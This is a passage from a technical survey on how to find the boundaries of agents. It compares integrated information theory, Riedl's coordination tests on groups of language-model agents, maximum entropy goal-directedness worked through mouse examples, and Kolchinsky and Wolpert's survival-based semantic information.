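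An anatomical map is also the same whether the mouse is awake or under anaesthetic. It can show which regions could support consciousness together, but the boundary of an experience at a particular moment should depend on what the neurons are doing. According to the University of Tokyo, the team's next step was to analyse networks based on recordings of neural activity.

### A computer and the system it simulates

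In computers, the boundary that IIT looks for can be completely independent of behaviour. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) studied pairs of systems built from simple on-off units. One system in each pair is a basic stored-program computer, which holds its instructions in memory and carries them out in order. Its program makes it functionally equivalent to the other system. By IIT's criteria, the two can still differ in the experience they support, whatever function the simulated system performs. Findlay and colleagues add that the same may be true of a computer that simulates the neurons in a person's brain.

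Defenders of IIT expect the boundaries to differ as well. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) predicts that a physical computer would probably divide into many parts with little causal structure of their own, whatever software it ran. The small networks in earlier sections suggest why. A clock that drives all other units and receives nothing back can't share a complex with them, for the same reason that SK can't join the yeast proteins. Computers also pass much of their data through narrow channels, like the bottleneck that split one of the networks studied by Albantakis and colleagues.

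*What we are is more than what we do* holds that an artificial brain, even one made of silicon, would be conscious if its physical parts affected one another in much the same way as the parts of a natural brain do.

The result depends on which variables the analyst starts from. Suppose a computer simulates four units that form a single complex, and stores their states in four memory cells. An analyst who reads those cells once per simulated step gets the same record the original system would produce. $A^*$ then gives each candidate the same score in both systems, so any rule based on it draws the same boundary. IIT draws a different one because it starts from the computer's physical units and how they can affect one another, including the many operations between two simulated steps.

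The memory cells may be the better choice of variables for someone looking for agents, since the simulated system's states and decisions appear there. Under IIT they are the wrong choice, because a stored description of a system has different causal powers from the system itself. No behavioural experiment could settle this disagreement, because the two systems are designed to behave alike and the computer's behaviour is equally compatible with one large complex, many small ones or none.

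### Groups of language-model agents

The same measures can be applied to teams of AI agents. Developers often explain such a team's success by claiming that the team is more than the sum of its parts. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested this idea with groups of ten agents, each run by a language model. Every agent proposes a number, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see one another's guesses or know how many agents there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

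The game is hard because agents that all react the same way overshoot together, first in one direction and then in the other. A group does better if some members make large adjustments while others hold still. Riedl ran 200 groups with the language model GPT-4.1 under each of three sets of instructions. The first gave only the rules, the second added a persona for each agent, with a name, occupation, personality and values, and the third also told each agent to think about what the others might do.

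Riedl's "practical criterion" compares what the group's error reveals about its next error with what the individual guesses reveal:

$$S_{\text{macro}} = I(V_t;V_{t+1})-\sum_{k=1}^{10} I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

$V_t$ is the difference between the group's total and the target in round $t$, and $X_{k,t}$ is how far agent $k$'s guess is from an equal share of the target. This measure is related to the whole-minus-sum score. A positive value means that the group's error predicts its own future better than the agents' separate contributions do when added together. Another measure, $I_3$, is the information that three agents' guesses jointly give about the next error. Riedl takes a high $I_3$ as a sign that the agents' behaviour is tightly coupled to the collective result.

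| Instructions | Practical criterion | Information from three agents, $I_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | Above zero ($p=1.5\times10^{-16}$) | Around zero ($p=0.97$) |
| Persona | Above zero ($p=6.6\times10^{-7}$) | Around zero ($p=0.85$) |
| Persona and thinking about others | Above zero ($p=0.02$) | Above zero ($p=3.5\times10^{-14}$) |

These values are corrected for the upward bias of short records and for trends over the course of a game. The two measures give almost opposite results. By the practical criterion, groups that had only the rules show the strongest evidence of being more than the sum of their parts, yet three of their agents give no information about where the group is heading. This may be because the practical criterion falls when agents hold the same information, and the instruction to think about others seems to make the agents more alike.

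Riedl also checked whether three agents together predict the next error better than the best pair among them. The gain was around zero in groups with personas, with or without the extra instruction, so the coordination that the extra instruction produced came from pairs of aligned agents. Groups with only the rules showed a small gain ($p=0.026$), but Riedl thinks it probably reflects passing chance correlations and repeated overshooting rather than lasting coordination.

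The evidence for single groups is weak. Only about 3.5 per cent of the groups passed the practical criterion at the usual 5 per cent level when compared with randomly shuffled versions of their own data, which is fewer than chance would normally produce. The result for all groups combined is still highly significant, which can happen if many groups have moderately low $p$-values or a few have extremely low ones. The tests can therefore indicate that groups of this kind tend to have collective structure, but they would be a poor way to decide whether a particular group forms a unit.

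Success at the game offers an outside check, with mixed results. The three sets of instructions led to similar success rates. Neither synergy (information that only a pair of agents provides jointly) nor redundancy predicted success alone, but groups with more of both did better ($p=0.014$). Riedl interprets this to mean that a good team needs a common aim and members who do different things. Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 gave broadly similar results, while the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to stop overshooting. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and the study used a single task. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) proposes using Riedl's tests to check whether a team's apparent emergence is genuine.

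None of these tests searches for a boundary. Riedl decided in advance that the ten agents were the group, and defined the group's error as the sum of their ten guesses. Riedl didn't compare the ten with nine of them, or with a larger set that included the program running the game. The agents affect one another only through that program's feedback. If an analyst listed the program as a separate variable and held it fixed, as IIT does with everything outside a candidate, no agent would influence another, and the ten would score zero as a system. Adding the program to the candidate would restore that influence.

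An experimental program for discovering agents searched for boundaries with a screening-off test instead of maximizing a measure. It took unlabelled recordings from several simple simulated agents in a shared environment and sorted the variables into clusters by mutual information. It then checked whether each cluster had an approximate Markov blanket, with a small leak allowed. If the check failed, the program could only sort the variables into fewer, larger clusters and try again. When agents shared resources or interacted in other ways, it quickly merged them into one, because any interaction counts as a leak.

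A rule that compares scores doesn't have to merge interacting agents. In the earlier example of two groups of three units joined by one link, each group scored higher than the whole network, so the groups could remain separate systems. The discovery program also merged agents that didn't interact, if they behaved identically. It treated several solar panels that responded in the same way to the same sunlight as a single agent. Riedl's ten guessers all receive the same feedback, so if they reacted to it identically, the program would probably count them as one agent, even though such a group would keep overshooting the target.

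## Using goal-directedness as the score

Grouping variables by mutual information can find solar panels that move together, but it doesn't show whether anything is pursuing a goal. $A^*$ and $\varphi_s$ don't either, since a ring of lamps that copy one another can score high on both. Someone looking for agents might therefore score each candidate by its goal-directedness instead, and maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is a natural measure to try.

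### Calculating MEG

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues base MEG on this idea and use random choice as the baseline.

In the main example, a piece of cheese is equally likely to be to a mouse's left or right. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The cheese's position is $S$, the mouse's move is the decision variable $D$, and whether it gets the cheese is the target variable $T$. A utility function $U$ represents how much the supposed agent values each outcome, with +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

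The goal alone doesn't determine how often the mouse should succeed. MacDermott and colleagues therefore use a family of predictions, one for each average utility that the mouse could achieve. Each prediction is the most random way of choosing that achieves its average, so it assumes nothing else about the mouse. For a single decision it has the form

$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'}e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d',s]}}$$

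When $\beta$ is zero, all moves are equally likely. As $\beta$ rises, the better move becomes more likely, and when it is negative, the worse move is favoured. MEG is the advantage over chance of the best prediction in the family, $\Pi_U$:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{D}\Big(\ln\pi'(D\mid \text{Pa}_D)-\ln\frac{1}{|\text{dom}(D)|}\Big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is how the system actually chooses, $\text{Pa}_D$ is whatever the decision responds to, and $|\text{dom}(D)|$ is the number of available options.

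For the mouse, the best prediction has $\beta=\ln 2$, which makes the probability of going towards the cheese 0.8. This prediction's average log-probability is $0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2=-0.50$, compared with $\ln\tfrac12=-0.69$ for chance, so MEG is 0.19 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 nats.

MEG is zero for a system that chooses at random or can't affect the target. Its upper limit is $\sum_D\ln|\text{dom}(D)|$, which a system reaches if every decision has a single best option and the system always takes it. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always runs toward it, because consistent avoidance is just as unlikely to happen by chance. Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, because halving $\beta$ then gives the same prediction.

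If the goal is unknown, the analyst names the target variables and takes the highest MEG over all utility functions on them. When the only outcomes are cheese and no cheese, there are effectively three utility functions, in which the mouse prefers cheese, prefers to avoid it, or doesn't care.

### From measuring agents to finding them

A boundary rule would try many sets of decision and target variables and keep the set with the highest MEG, instead of taking the analyst's choice of variables as given. No published work appears to have proposed or tested such a rule, although several papers come close.

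*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) treats a group as one agent if a simpler model with a single rational decision-maker correctly predicts what the group does, including after interventions. For example, some learning programs consist of an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which predicts the reward for those actions. The actor maximizes the critic's prediction and the critic minimizes its own error, so neither directly maximizes the reward. The paper proves that in a simple one-step case, the two together behave exactly like a single agent that directly maximizes the reward.

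They also applied the idea to a simulation of five countries, in which 1,000 citizens vote on pollution levels. They modelled each country as one agent, changed the citizens' preferences, and compared the model's predictions with the new results. Their baseline was a prediction that nothing would change.

| Voting method | Change in error compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Citizens report their preferences, with payments that reward honesty | 95.0% lower |
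| The median vote wins | 88.6% lower |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 9.3% higher |

A country was therefore a useful "agent" under the first two methods but not under the third. The simulation fixed the countries' borders in advance, so it didn't test whether grouping citizens differently would have predicted the results better.

The essay *unsupervised agent discovery*, which describes the clustering program from the previous section, proposes finding a boundary first and then inferring the goal of whatever is inside by finding the reward function that best explains its actions. The program doesn't yet include the second step. Because goals play no part in choosing the boundary, the inferred goal can't be used to correct a wrong boundary.

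*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) takes a third approach, from physics, and links goal-directed behaviour to an open subsystem whose entropy falls. An agent that reaches the same goal from many starting points ends up in a more predictable state than it began in, and the information about where it started must pass to something outside its boundary. According to the paper, whether a system shows goal-directed behaviour depends on where someone draws that boundary. The requirement that information pass outside, which MEG lacks, would count against a boundary around everything, because the information would have nowhere to go.

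The calculations below apply the definition of MEG to invented examples, and none of them comes from MacDermott and colleagues.

### Strangers merge into one agent

Suppose two mice live in separate boxes, and each goes towards its own cheese with probability 0.8. If we treat them as one agent, its utility function can be the number of pieces of cheese they reach. The best prediction for the pair then combines the best predictions for each mouse, so the pair's MEG score is the sum of their individual scores, 0.39. Choosing the boundary with the highest score therefore selects the pair over either mouse, and a thousand unrelated mice over the pair.

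A pair of mice can score higher than a single mouse even if the two have different goals. If one mouse always finds its cheese and the other always avoids it, a utility function that rewards the first mouse finding its cheese and penalizes the second finding its own gives the pair a score of 1.39, twice that of a single perfect mouse.

This resembles the growth of $A^*$, but MEG isn't monotone. Suppose a gate opens only if two mice both push it. The first always pushes, and the second pushes half the time at random. With the gate as the target, the first mouse alone scores 0.69. The two together score only 0.26, because if they shared that goal, both should push more often than not. The best-fitting prediction is that each pushes with probability 0.75, which is too low for the first mouse and too high for the second.

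Fixing the target also keeps unrelated agents out of the boundary in some cases. If the only target is the first mouse's cheese, a mouse in another box can't affect it, so the pair scores the same as the first mouse alone. A preference for smaller sets then correctly selects the first mouse. But if the target is the total amount of cheese eaten, both mice affect it and the pair again scores higher.

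Dividing MEG by its upper limit gives an average, which, like $A^*$ divided by the number of lamps, doesn't show whether the members belong together. The mouse that succeeds 80 per cent of the time scores $0.19/0.69=0.28$, and so does a pair of such mice. A single decision that is always the only best choice already scores the maximum of 1, so no team could score higher.

### Targets move towards the action

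The choice of target causes a different problem. An agent that wants a distant result usually has to bring about other things first, and MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem about these "pseudo-terminal goals". Suppose that some variables $M$ lie between the decisions and the target and screen one off from the other, so that once we know $M$, the decisions tell us nothing more about $T$. Then

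$$\text{MEG}_T(D)\le\text{MEG}_M(D)$$

The proof turns any utility function on $T$ into one on $M$:

$$U_M(m)=\sum_t P(t\mid m)\,U_T(t)$$

The probability of $t$ given $m$ doesn't depend on how the agent chooses, so every way of choosing has the same expected utility under both functions. Every prediction available with target $T$ is therefore also available with target $M$. As MacDermott and colleagues put it, an agent that is goal-directed towards next week must also be goal-directed towards tomorrow. This helps someone who wants to detect goals without watching an agent for years, but it also means that a search over targets never has to go beyond the nearest variables that screen off later ones from the agent's choices.

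In the mouse example, the nearest such target is the mouse's own move together with the cheese's position. These two determine whether the mouse gets the cheese, and the perfect mouse scores the full 0.69 towards them. It scores 0 towards its move alone, because it goes left as often as right and no fixed preference between the two would predict its move. MacDermott and colleagues warn that every deterministic policy has maximal goal-directedness towards its own actions. As the mouse example shows, this may require the target to include what the policy responds to as well as the action.

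With the move and the cheese's position both in the target, a utility function can reward whatever the system usually does in each situation. For a single decision, MEG then becomes

$$\text{MEG}_{\{S,D\}}(D)=\ln|\text{dom}(D)|-H(D\mid S)$$

where $H(D\mid S)$ is the uncertainty about the move, in nats, once the cheese's position is known. This measures how predictable the response is, and the cheese no longer matters. A lamp that copies a switch scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse, because it could be "trying" to match the switch. A search that is free to choose its targets would therefore find agents in every reliable mechanism.

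To avoid such results, MacDermott and colleagues suggest either leaving the system's actions out of the target or penalizing complicated utility functions. The penalty wouldn't exclude the lamp, since "match the switch" is about as simple as "get the cheese".

Recording more detail can also raise a score. If the mouse can run in four directions and only one leads to the cheese, a perfect mouse scores $\ln 4=1.39$ instead of 0.69. If two of the four lead to the cheese and the mouse always uses the same one, it scores 0.69 for getting the cheese, because the goal doesn't predict which of the two it will choose. If the analyst redefines the goal as getting the cheese by that route, the score returns to 1.39, even though the mouse's behavior hasn't changed.

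### Subtracting the members' scores

Information measures can exclude unrelated parts by subtracting what each part predicts separately. The same step seems natural for MEG, where the analyst would score two mice as a pair and then subtract their individual scores. The result depends on how each mouse's partner behaves while the analyst scores that mouse. The partner can behave as usual, or the analyst can replace its moves with random ones, as IIT replaces severed connections with noise.

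Three pairs of perfect mice show the difference:

- **Separate cheeses.** Each mouse goes to its own cheese.
- **Matching a signal.** A light shows left or right, and the mice get food only if both go the way it shows.
- **Agreeing.** Both mice see a coin toss and go left for heads and right for tails. They get food whenever they go the same way, whichever way that is.

The two moves are separate decision variables. In the last two cases, each mouse sees only the light or the coin. The table gives the scores in nats.

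| Pair | Pair's score | Each member, usual partner | Difference | Each member, random partner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cheeses | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Matching a signal | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Agreeing | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 1.39 |

With the usual partner, none of the pairs counts as a team. In the agreement game, a mouse whose partner follows the coin can get food only by following the coin too, so the goal explains its behaviour perfectly without treating the pair as an agent. If the partner acts randomly instead, the mouse has an even chance of agreeing whatever it does, so its own score falls to zero and the whole 1.39 comes from treating the pair as an agent.

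If each mouse makes the right move only 80 per cent of the time, every 0.69 in the table becomes 0.19 and every 1.39 becomes 0.39, so the pattern is the same.

The signal game seems to involve teamwork, since neither mouse can succeed unless the other does its part, but both versions of subtraction fail to detect this. With a random partner, following the light raises a mouse's chance of food from 0 to one half instead of from 0 to 1. That halves how much the mouse's choice matters. MEG doesn't change, though, because following the light is still the only best move and MEG ignores the scale of utilities to stay independent of their units. To count the pair as a team, a rule would need to measure how much each mouse's choice matters, as well as how well the goal predicts that choice.

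The agreement score also depends on the choice of variables. If the analyst records both moves as a single variable with four values, the pair scores 0.69 instead of 1.39. This is because one decision-maker controlling both mice could choose at random between sending both left and sending both right, and they would still always agree. The analyst can then predict from the goal that the mice agree, but not which way they go. Subtracting the two members' scores, each measured with the usual partner in place, from the pair's score gives −0.69.

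Jørgensen and colleagues find a similar problem in their own test. In one of their games, two players with the same goal earn 1 point if both choose 0, 2 points if both choose 1, and nothing otherwise. If each player only picks the best response to the other's choice, they can get stuck at 0, because neither gains by changing alone. A single agent making both choices would always pick 1, so the pair doesn't count as one agent. If each player instead assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, both choose 1 and the pair does count. The test's result therefore depends on what the analyst assumes about how the players reason.

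### Scent as part of the mouse

Random replacement detects the agreement team, but it can also count an agent's surroundings as part of the agent. In a longer example from MacDermott and colleagues, the mouse doesn't see the cheese and has to smell which direction it is in. Suppose the scent always indicates the right direction and the mouse always follows it. If an analyst treats the scent as a decision variable and the cheese as the target, the scent alone scores 0.69, because the mouse reaches the cheese only if the scent indicates the right direction.

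The scent and the mouse together score 1.39. If the scent becomes random, following it no longer helps the mouse, and if the mouse moves at random, the scent makes no difference. Both individual scores therefore drop to zero, and subtracting them leaves the joint score at 1.39, the same as the agreement team's. The rule would include some of the air within the mouse's boundary. It would do the same with any reliable channel that carries information from the world to the decision, and a longer chain of relays would score even higher.

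A possible remedy is to check whether each part would behave differently if its circumstances changed. If an experimenter makes the cheese taste bad, a mouse that can learn will eventually stop following the scent, but the scent will keep indicating the cheese. Jørgensen and colleagues include this kind of requirement in their definition of a "non-trivial" agent, whose way of choosing must differ between at least two settings of the rest of the system. They prove that, under certain conditions, parts that never adapt can't together form such an agent. This would exclude the scent, the lamp that copies a switch, and any mouse that follows scents by a fixed reflex.

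MEG was partly a response to an earlier method, by Zachary Kenton and others, that identified agents by how they adapt. MacDermott and colleagues object that the method requires someone to label certain variables as "mechanisms", which set how other variables behave. It finds an agent in the mouse example with these labels and none without them, although the two models are essentially the same. Abel and colleagues make the related point that two plausible choices of causal variables for the same system can lead to opposite conclusions about whether it contains an agent. So an adaptation test would make the boundary more believable, but the boundary would still depend on how the analyst describes the system.

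### Searching with an uncertain score

If each of ten variables can be a decision, a target, both or neither, there are about a million combinations. The analyst has to calculate MEG separately for each one, and each calculation is itself a search.

When the goal is known and the decision-maker sees the full state of its surroundings, this inner search is manageable. The algorithm starts with a value of $\beta$ and compares the utility the real system achieves with the utility the predicted behavior would achieve. If the real system does better, the algorithm raises $\beta$; otherwise, it lowers $\beta$. The accuracy of the prediction has only one peak as $\beta$ changes, so this process approaches the $\beta$ that gives the most accurate prediction.

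When the goal is unknown, the algorithm must also adjust the utility function, which MacDermott and colleagues represent with a neural network. The search can then stop at a local peak, so the result is only a lower bound on MEG. Their experiments suggest that the gap matters. They trained policies for a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top row, a goal in the top right corner, and wind that sometimes pushes the agent towards the cliff. They then made the goal region larger and measured the best policy for each size:

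| Squares in the goal region | MEG with the true goal | MEG with an unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

With a single goal square, the search averaged 34.3, although the true goal scores 37.8. A complete search that included the true goal would have returned at least 37.8. The algorithm most likely missed the best utility function, but the network may also have been unable to represent the true goal exactly.

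An error of this size could easily change a boundary. Suppose one candidate has a true MEG of 37.8 and another has 36. If the search finds 34.3 for the first and 35.5 for the second, the method picks the wrong candidate. Larger candidates probably have more complicated utility functions, so their scores may fall further below their true MEG. This could cause the method to miss a real team, or it could cancel some of the bias towards large sets, and an analyst couldn't tell which from the results.

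The other rows show how a search over utility functions can replace the goal with a narrower one. When the goal region has four squares, the best policy heads for the nearest ones. A utility function that rewards only the nearest squares predicts this behaviour much better than the true goal does, and the score nearly doubles. For a policy that makes random moves 10 per cent of the time, the score rises more than tenfold, from 2.4 with the true reward to 26.1 with the best utility function found.

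The calculation is harder for teams because the algorithms apply to problems in which each decision responds to the full current state, whereas members of a team often know different things. A boundary search would also need experiments that replace the behaviour of every set of variables that might be an agent, including sets such as half of a mouse, or a mouse and part of the air. Such experiments are possible in a simulation, but rarely in an animal or a company.

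### The eye of the beholder

According to MacDermott and colleagues, MEG can be misleadingly low if a system pursues something nobody thought to measure, and it can change when a variable has many possible values instead of two. They recommend treating MEG as the evidence that a set of variables provides about goal-directedness, so a low score doesn't prove that a system has no goals. On this reading, two unrelated mice can score high together because watching both gives more evidence of goal-directed behaviour than watching one. A rule that selects the set with the most evidence therefore won't necessarily select a single agent.

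"Measuring Goal-Directedness" also warns that MEG reflects only the situations a system actually meets. Two nearly identical policies can have very different scores if different first moves lead them to spend their time in different places. A boundary found in one environment might therefore not hold in another.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measure like MEG shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Several of their examples modify the mouse story. If there is no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way to get it as any other, so they argue that the definition makes every mouse equally goal-directed towards cheese. If a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse falls in no matter which way it goes, they say that how goal-directed the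 mouse is depends on how the analyst models the choice.

These two cases seem less damaging than they suggest. When there is no cheese, every mouse scores zero, which MacDermott and colleagues interpret as an absence of evidence for goal-directedness. MEG is also zero for the black hole if the target is whether the mouse falls in, because the result is the same whatever the mouse chooses. It becomes positive only if the analyst adds something to the target that the mouse can affect, such as the direction it takes.

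Their objection about detail is stronger. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or simply to stop being hungry. If the evidence never separates these goals, MEG gives them all the same score. An experimenter could separate two of them by offering a different food, but finer distinctions would always remain untested. This matters for choosing a boundary when the goals involve different variables, because each description can favour a different set of variables.

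Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that respond to each other's choices. Each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, which depends on what the other expects. The causal graph therefore contains a loop, so MEG can't be applied, and methods from game theory quickly require too much computation. Recording the moves in sequence removes the loop from the graph, but the mice may still need to reason about each other. Scoring the pair as one decision-maker avoids that reasoning, but it assumes that the pair is a single agent, which a boundary rule is supposed to test.

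MacDermott and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human control over goal-directed systems, answers the general worry that goals are only interpretations by arguing that MEG-style measures make the interpretation explicit, because they use a stated set of candidate goals. Rajcic and Søgaard accept something similar, that such measures can be useful tools if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

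That answer works well for MEG's original purpose, because once an analyst has named the decisions and the target, MEG has a definite value that other people can check. The answer works less well for a boundary rule, which needs meaningful comparisons between scores for different decisions and targets. Each score is relative to its own variables, so a higher score may only reflect a description with more options or a more convenient goal.

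### What a usable rule would need

A rule based on MEG should fix its targets before the search begins. The targets should be outcomes, such as whether a gate opens, that matter independently of the score, and they should exclude the actions of any candidate. The rule would then find which candidates are pursuing a particular outcome, a narrower task than finding every agent in a system.

It also needs a correction for size and a stated cut. One way to provide both is to score a candidate by what remains after the weakest cut, with random behaviour on the other side:

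$$G(D)=\min_{\text{cuts}}\Big[\text{MEG}_T(D)-\sum_k \text{MEG}_T(D_k\mid\text{the other parts act at random})\Big]$$

Here $D_1, D_2,\dots$ are the parts that the cut creates. Decisions outside the candidate continue as usual. A single decision can't be cut, so we assume it keeps its whole MEG.

This rule handles the first set of mice fairly well. It separates the mice with their own cheeses and joins the pair that has to agree, although it still misses the teamwork in the signal game. Larger teams reveal another weakness. Suppose every member sees the same coin toss and follows it, and they succeed only if they all agree:

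| Members | $G$ for the whole team | $G$ for one member |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.69 |

A team of four scores zero because an analyst can split it into two pairs. When one pair acts at random, the members of the other can still improve their chance of success by agreeing with each other. Each pair scores 1.39 on its own, so together they account for the team's entire score of 2.77. The rule treats a team of two as one agent, ties a team of three with its members, and splits a team of four into individuals, even though all three teams work in the same way.

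Allowing only cuts that remove one member at a time would raise the score of the team of four to 0.69, since a member whose partners all act at random scores zero. But those cuts can't separate two unrelated pairs. If each pair has its own coin and its own reward for agreeing, the four mice together score 1.39, the same as either pair alone. A size penalty could break that tie in favour of the pairs, but it would also break up the real team of four, which ties with its individual members.

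## Survival-relevant information, and integration before goals

A rule based on goal-directedness needs someone to choose the goal, and the result depends heavily on that choice. One way to avoid this choice is to give every candidate the same goal of continuing to exist. Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert do this in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, which defines semantic information as the part of a system's information about its surroundings that helps the system continue to exist. On their view, a system is an agent to the extent that it has a large amount of semantic information, so searching for the boundaries and timescales that maximize it could find agents automatically.

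### Survival as low entropy

Let $S_0$ and $E_0$ be the starting states of a candidate and its surroundings, and let $S_\tau$ be the candidate's state after a time $\tau$. The candidate's *viability* is its negative entropy at that time:

$$V=-H(S_\tau)$$

The entropy describes a collection of similar systems, such as many bacteria in similar pools. Viability is high if nearly all of them end up in a small number of states. Living things have to stay within a tiny fraction of their possible states. Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate that the atoms of an *E. coli* bacterium have about $2^{46{,}000{,}000}$ possible arrangements for every one that makes a living bacterium.

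If a candidate has $N$ possible states and can survive in only $K$ of them, its probability of survival is at most about

$$\frac{\log_2 N-H(S_\tau)}{\log_2 N-\log_2 K}$$

For example, suppose a system has $2^{100}$ possible states and can survive in $2^{20}$ of them. Its probability of survival is at most one half if its entropy is 60 bits, and at most one eighth if its entropy is 90 bits. Low entropy doesn't guarantee survival, though, because a system can also settle reliably into a dead state. It also doesn't guarantee that the system stays the same kind of thing, since a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy.

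To test whether information contributes to viability, the analyst scrambles it by making the starting states of the candidate and its surroundings independent, while keeping the probabilities of each one's states the same. The system then runs as usual until time $\tau$, and the resulting drop in viability is the *value* of the information.

Suppose birds in several forests have hidden food and remember where it is. If an experimenter swaps the birds between forests, their memories no longer match the hiding places, and more of them die within a year. Swapping rocks between fields barely changes how many crumble in a year. A hurricane needs a constant supply of energy from a warm sea, but moving it to another patch of warm sea barely changes its chance of lasting another hour. A rule that maximized viability would favour the rock, while a rule that maximizes the value of information gives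 both the rock and the hurricane a score near zero.

The value doesn't reveal how much of the information matters. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a system that has 1 bit about which of two places contains food and 1,000 further bits that make no difference to its survival. To separate the useful bit from the rest, the analyst tries partial scramblings. Each one groups some states of the surroundings together and removes the candidate's information about differences within a group. The amount of semantic information is the least that an analyst can leave in place without changing viability:

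$$\min_{\phi}\; I(S_0;\phi(E_0))\quad\text{such that}\quad V_\phi=V$$

Here $\phi$ is a way of grouping the states, and $V_\phi$ is the viability after the corresponding scrambling.

This definition counts information in full whether scrambling it would be fatal or have only a slight effect. Suppose granite always lies in wet fields and chalk in dry ones, and swapping them would wear the chalk away very slightly faster. The information has almost no value, but scrambling it changes viability, so the whole bit counts as semantic. A rock could then have nearly as much semantic information as a simple animal. In their calculations, Kolchinsky and Wolpert round viability to five decimal places, which removes the smallest effects but introduces a threshold.

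### An agent that knows where its food is

Their worked example is an agent on a line of five places. One unit of food is equally likely to be in any of them. The agent starts in the middle with a perfect memory of the food's location, moves one place towards it at each step, and eats when it is within one place of the food. It dies if it goes five steps without eating. There are many more ways of being dead than alive, so the dead state adds 100 bits of entropy.

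The agent starts with $\log_2 5\approx 2.32$ bits of information about the food, but it doesn't need all of them. If the food is in one of the three middle places, the agent can eat without moving, so it doesn't matter which one. The agent only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, in the middle or at the right end. These cases have probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, which gives 1.37 bits of semantic information.

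Over five steps, the value of the information is about 22.1 bits. Most of this follows from the model's rules. An agent with a scrambled memory starves only if the food is at one end and the memory doesn't lead it there, which happens 24 per cent of the time. Each death adds 100 bits. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also divide the value by the information the agent started with, which gives a *thermodynamic multiplier* of about 9.5. A multiplier above 1 means the information is worth more to the system than the minimum energy needed to acquire it.

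In a second version, the agent moves away from where it remembers the food. It starves whenever the food is at either end, and scrambling its memory would sometimes send it toward the food. The value of its information is therefore negative (−13.7 bits), but the amount of semantic information is again 1.37 bits. A rule that maximized the amount would rank this agent equally with one that uses its memory to find food, while a rule that maximized the value would rank it below a rock. Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave open which of their measures is best for finding agents.

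### Moving the boundary in the example

These numbers are for one boundary, with the agent inside and the food outside. We can also use the model's rules to estimate the value for other boundaries. Suppose we divide the model into three parts: the agent's memory, its body (its position and how well fed it is), and the food, which disappears when the agent eats it.

| Candidate | Value of its information (bits) |
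|---|---|
| Memory | 0 |
| Body | 0 |
| Food | About 1 |
| Body and memory | 22.1 |
| Body and food | About the same |
| Memory and food | 0 |
| All three | 0 |

Adding more to the candidate can lower the score, because a candidate that includes everything has no surroundings to have information about. The rule also correctly joins the memory to the body. The memory never changes, so scrambling can't harm it, and the body always starts in the same state, so it carries no information of its own.

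But the rule doesn't determine whether the memory or the food belongs with the body. The memory and the food match at the start, and the body dies if someone breaks the match, whether the analyst puts the memory inside the boundary and the food outside or the reverse. The measure also counts being eaten as a benefit to the food. When the agent's memory holds correct information, the agent is certain to eat the food, so the food reliably ends up in one state, "gone", and its entropy is low.

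Unrelated agents are a problem here too. Two food-seekers in separate worlds have a combined value of 44.2 bits, so the rule selects the pair over either one alone. Using the multiplier instead doesn't help, because the pair's multiplier is still 9.5.

### Timescales and starting conditions

The choice of $\tau$ affects the score as much as the boundary does. In the model, no agent can starve in the first four steps, so scrambling its memory has little effect on viability over three steps. The model also has only one unit of food, so an agent that eats it starves a few steps later. Over twenty steps, nearly every agent dies whether or not it knew where the food was, and the value is again close to zero. For a human, Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest a timescale between about 100 milliseconds, the fastest reaction time, and 100 years. They propose searching over timescales and keeping the one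 with the highest score. This would select about five steps in the model, but searching over many timescales also gives each candidate more chances to score high by accident.

They also suggest searching for the starting conditions that give the highest value, which they interpret as the conditions the system is best fitted to. If the food is always at one end or the other, half of all scrambled agents starve, and the value rises to roughly 50 bits. But the amount of semantic information falls from 1.37 bits to 1, because the agent now needs to distinguish only two cases. The two measures would therefore select different starting conditions for the same agent.

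This search could even find agency in ordinary lumps of matter. Suppose half the lumps are ice, which always starts in freezing water, and half are salt, which always starts in a hot, dry tin. All of them last. If someone scrambles the pairing, ice melts in the tins and salt dissolves in the water. The match between lump and surroundings therefore has great survival value, even though neither the ice nor the salt did anything to create it.

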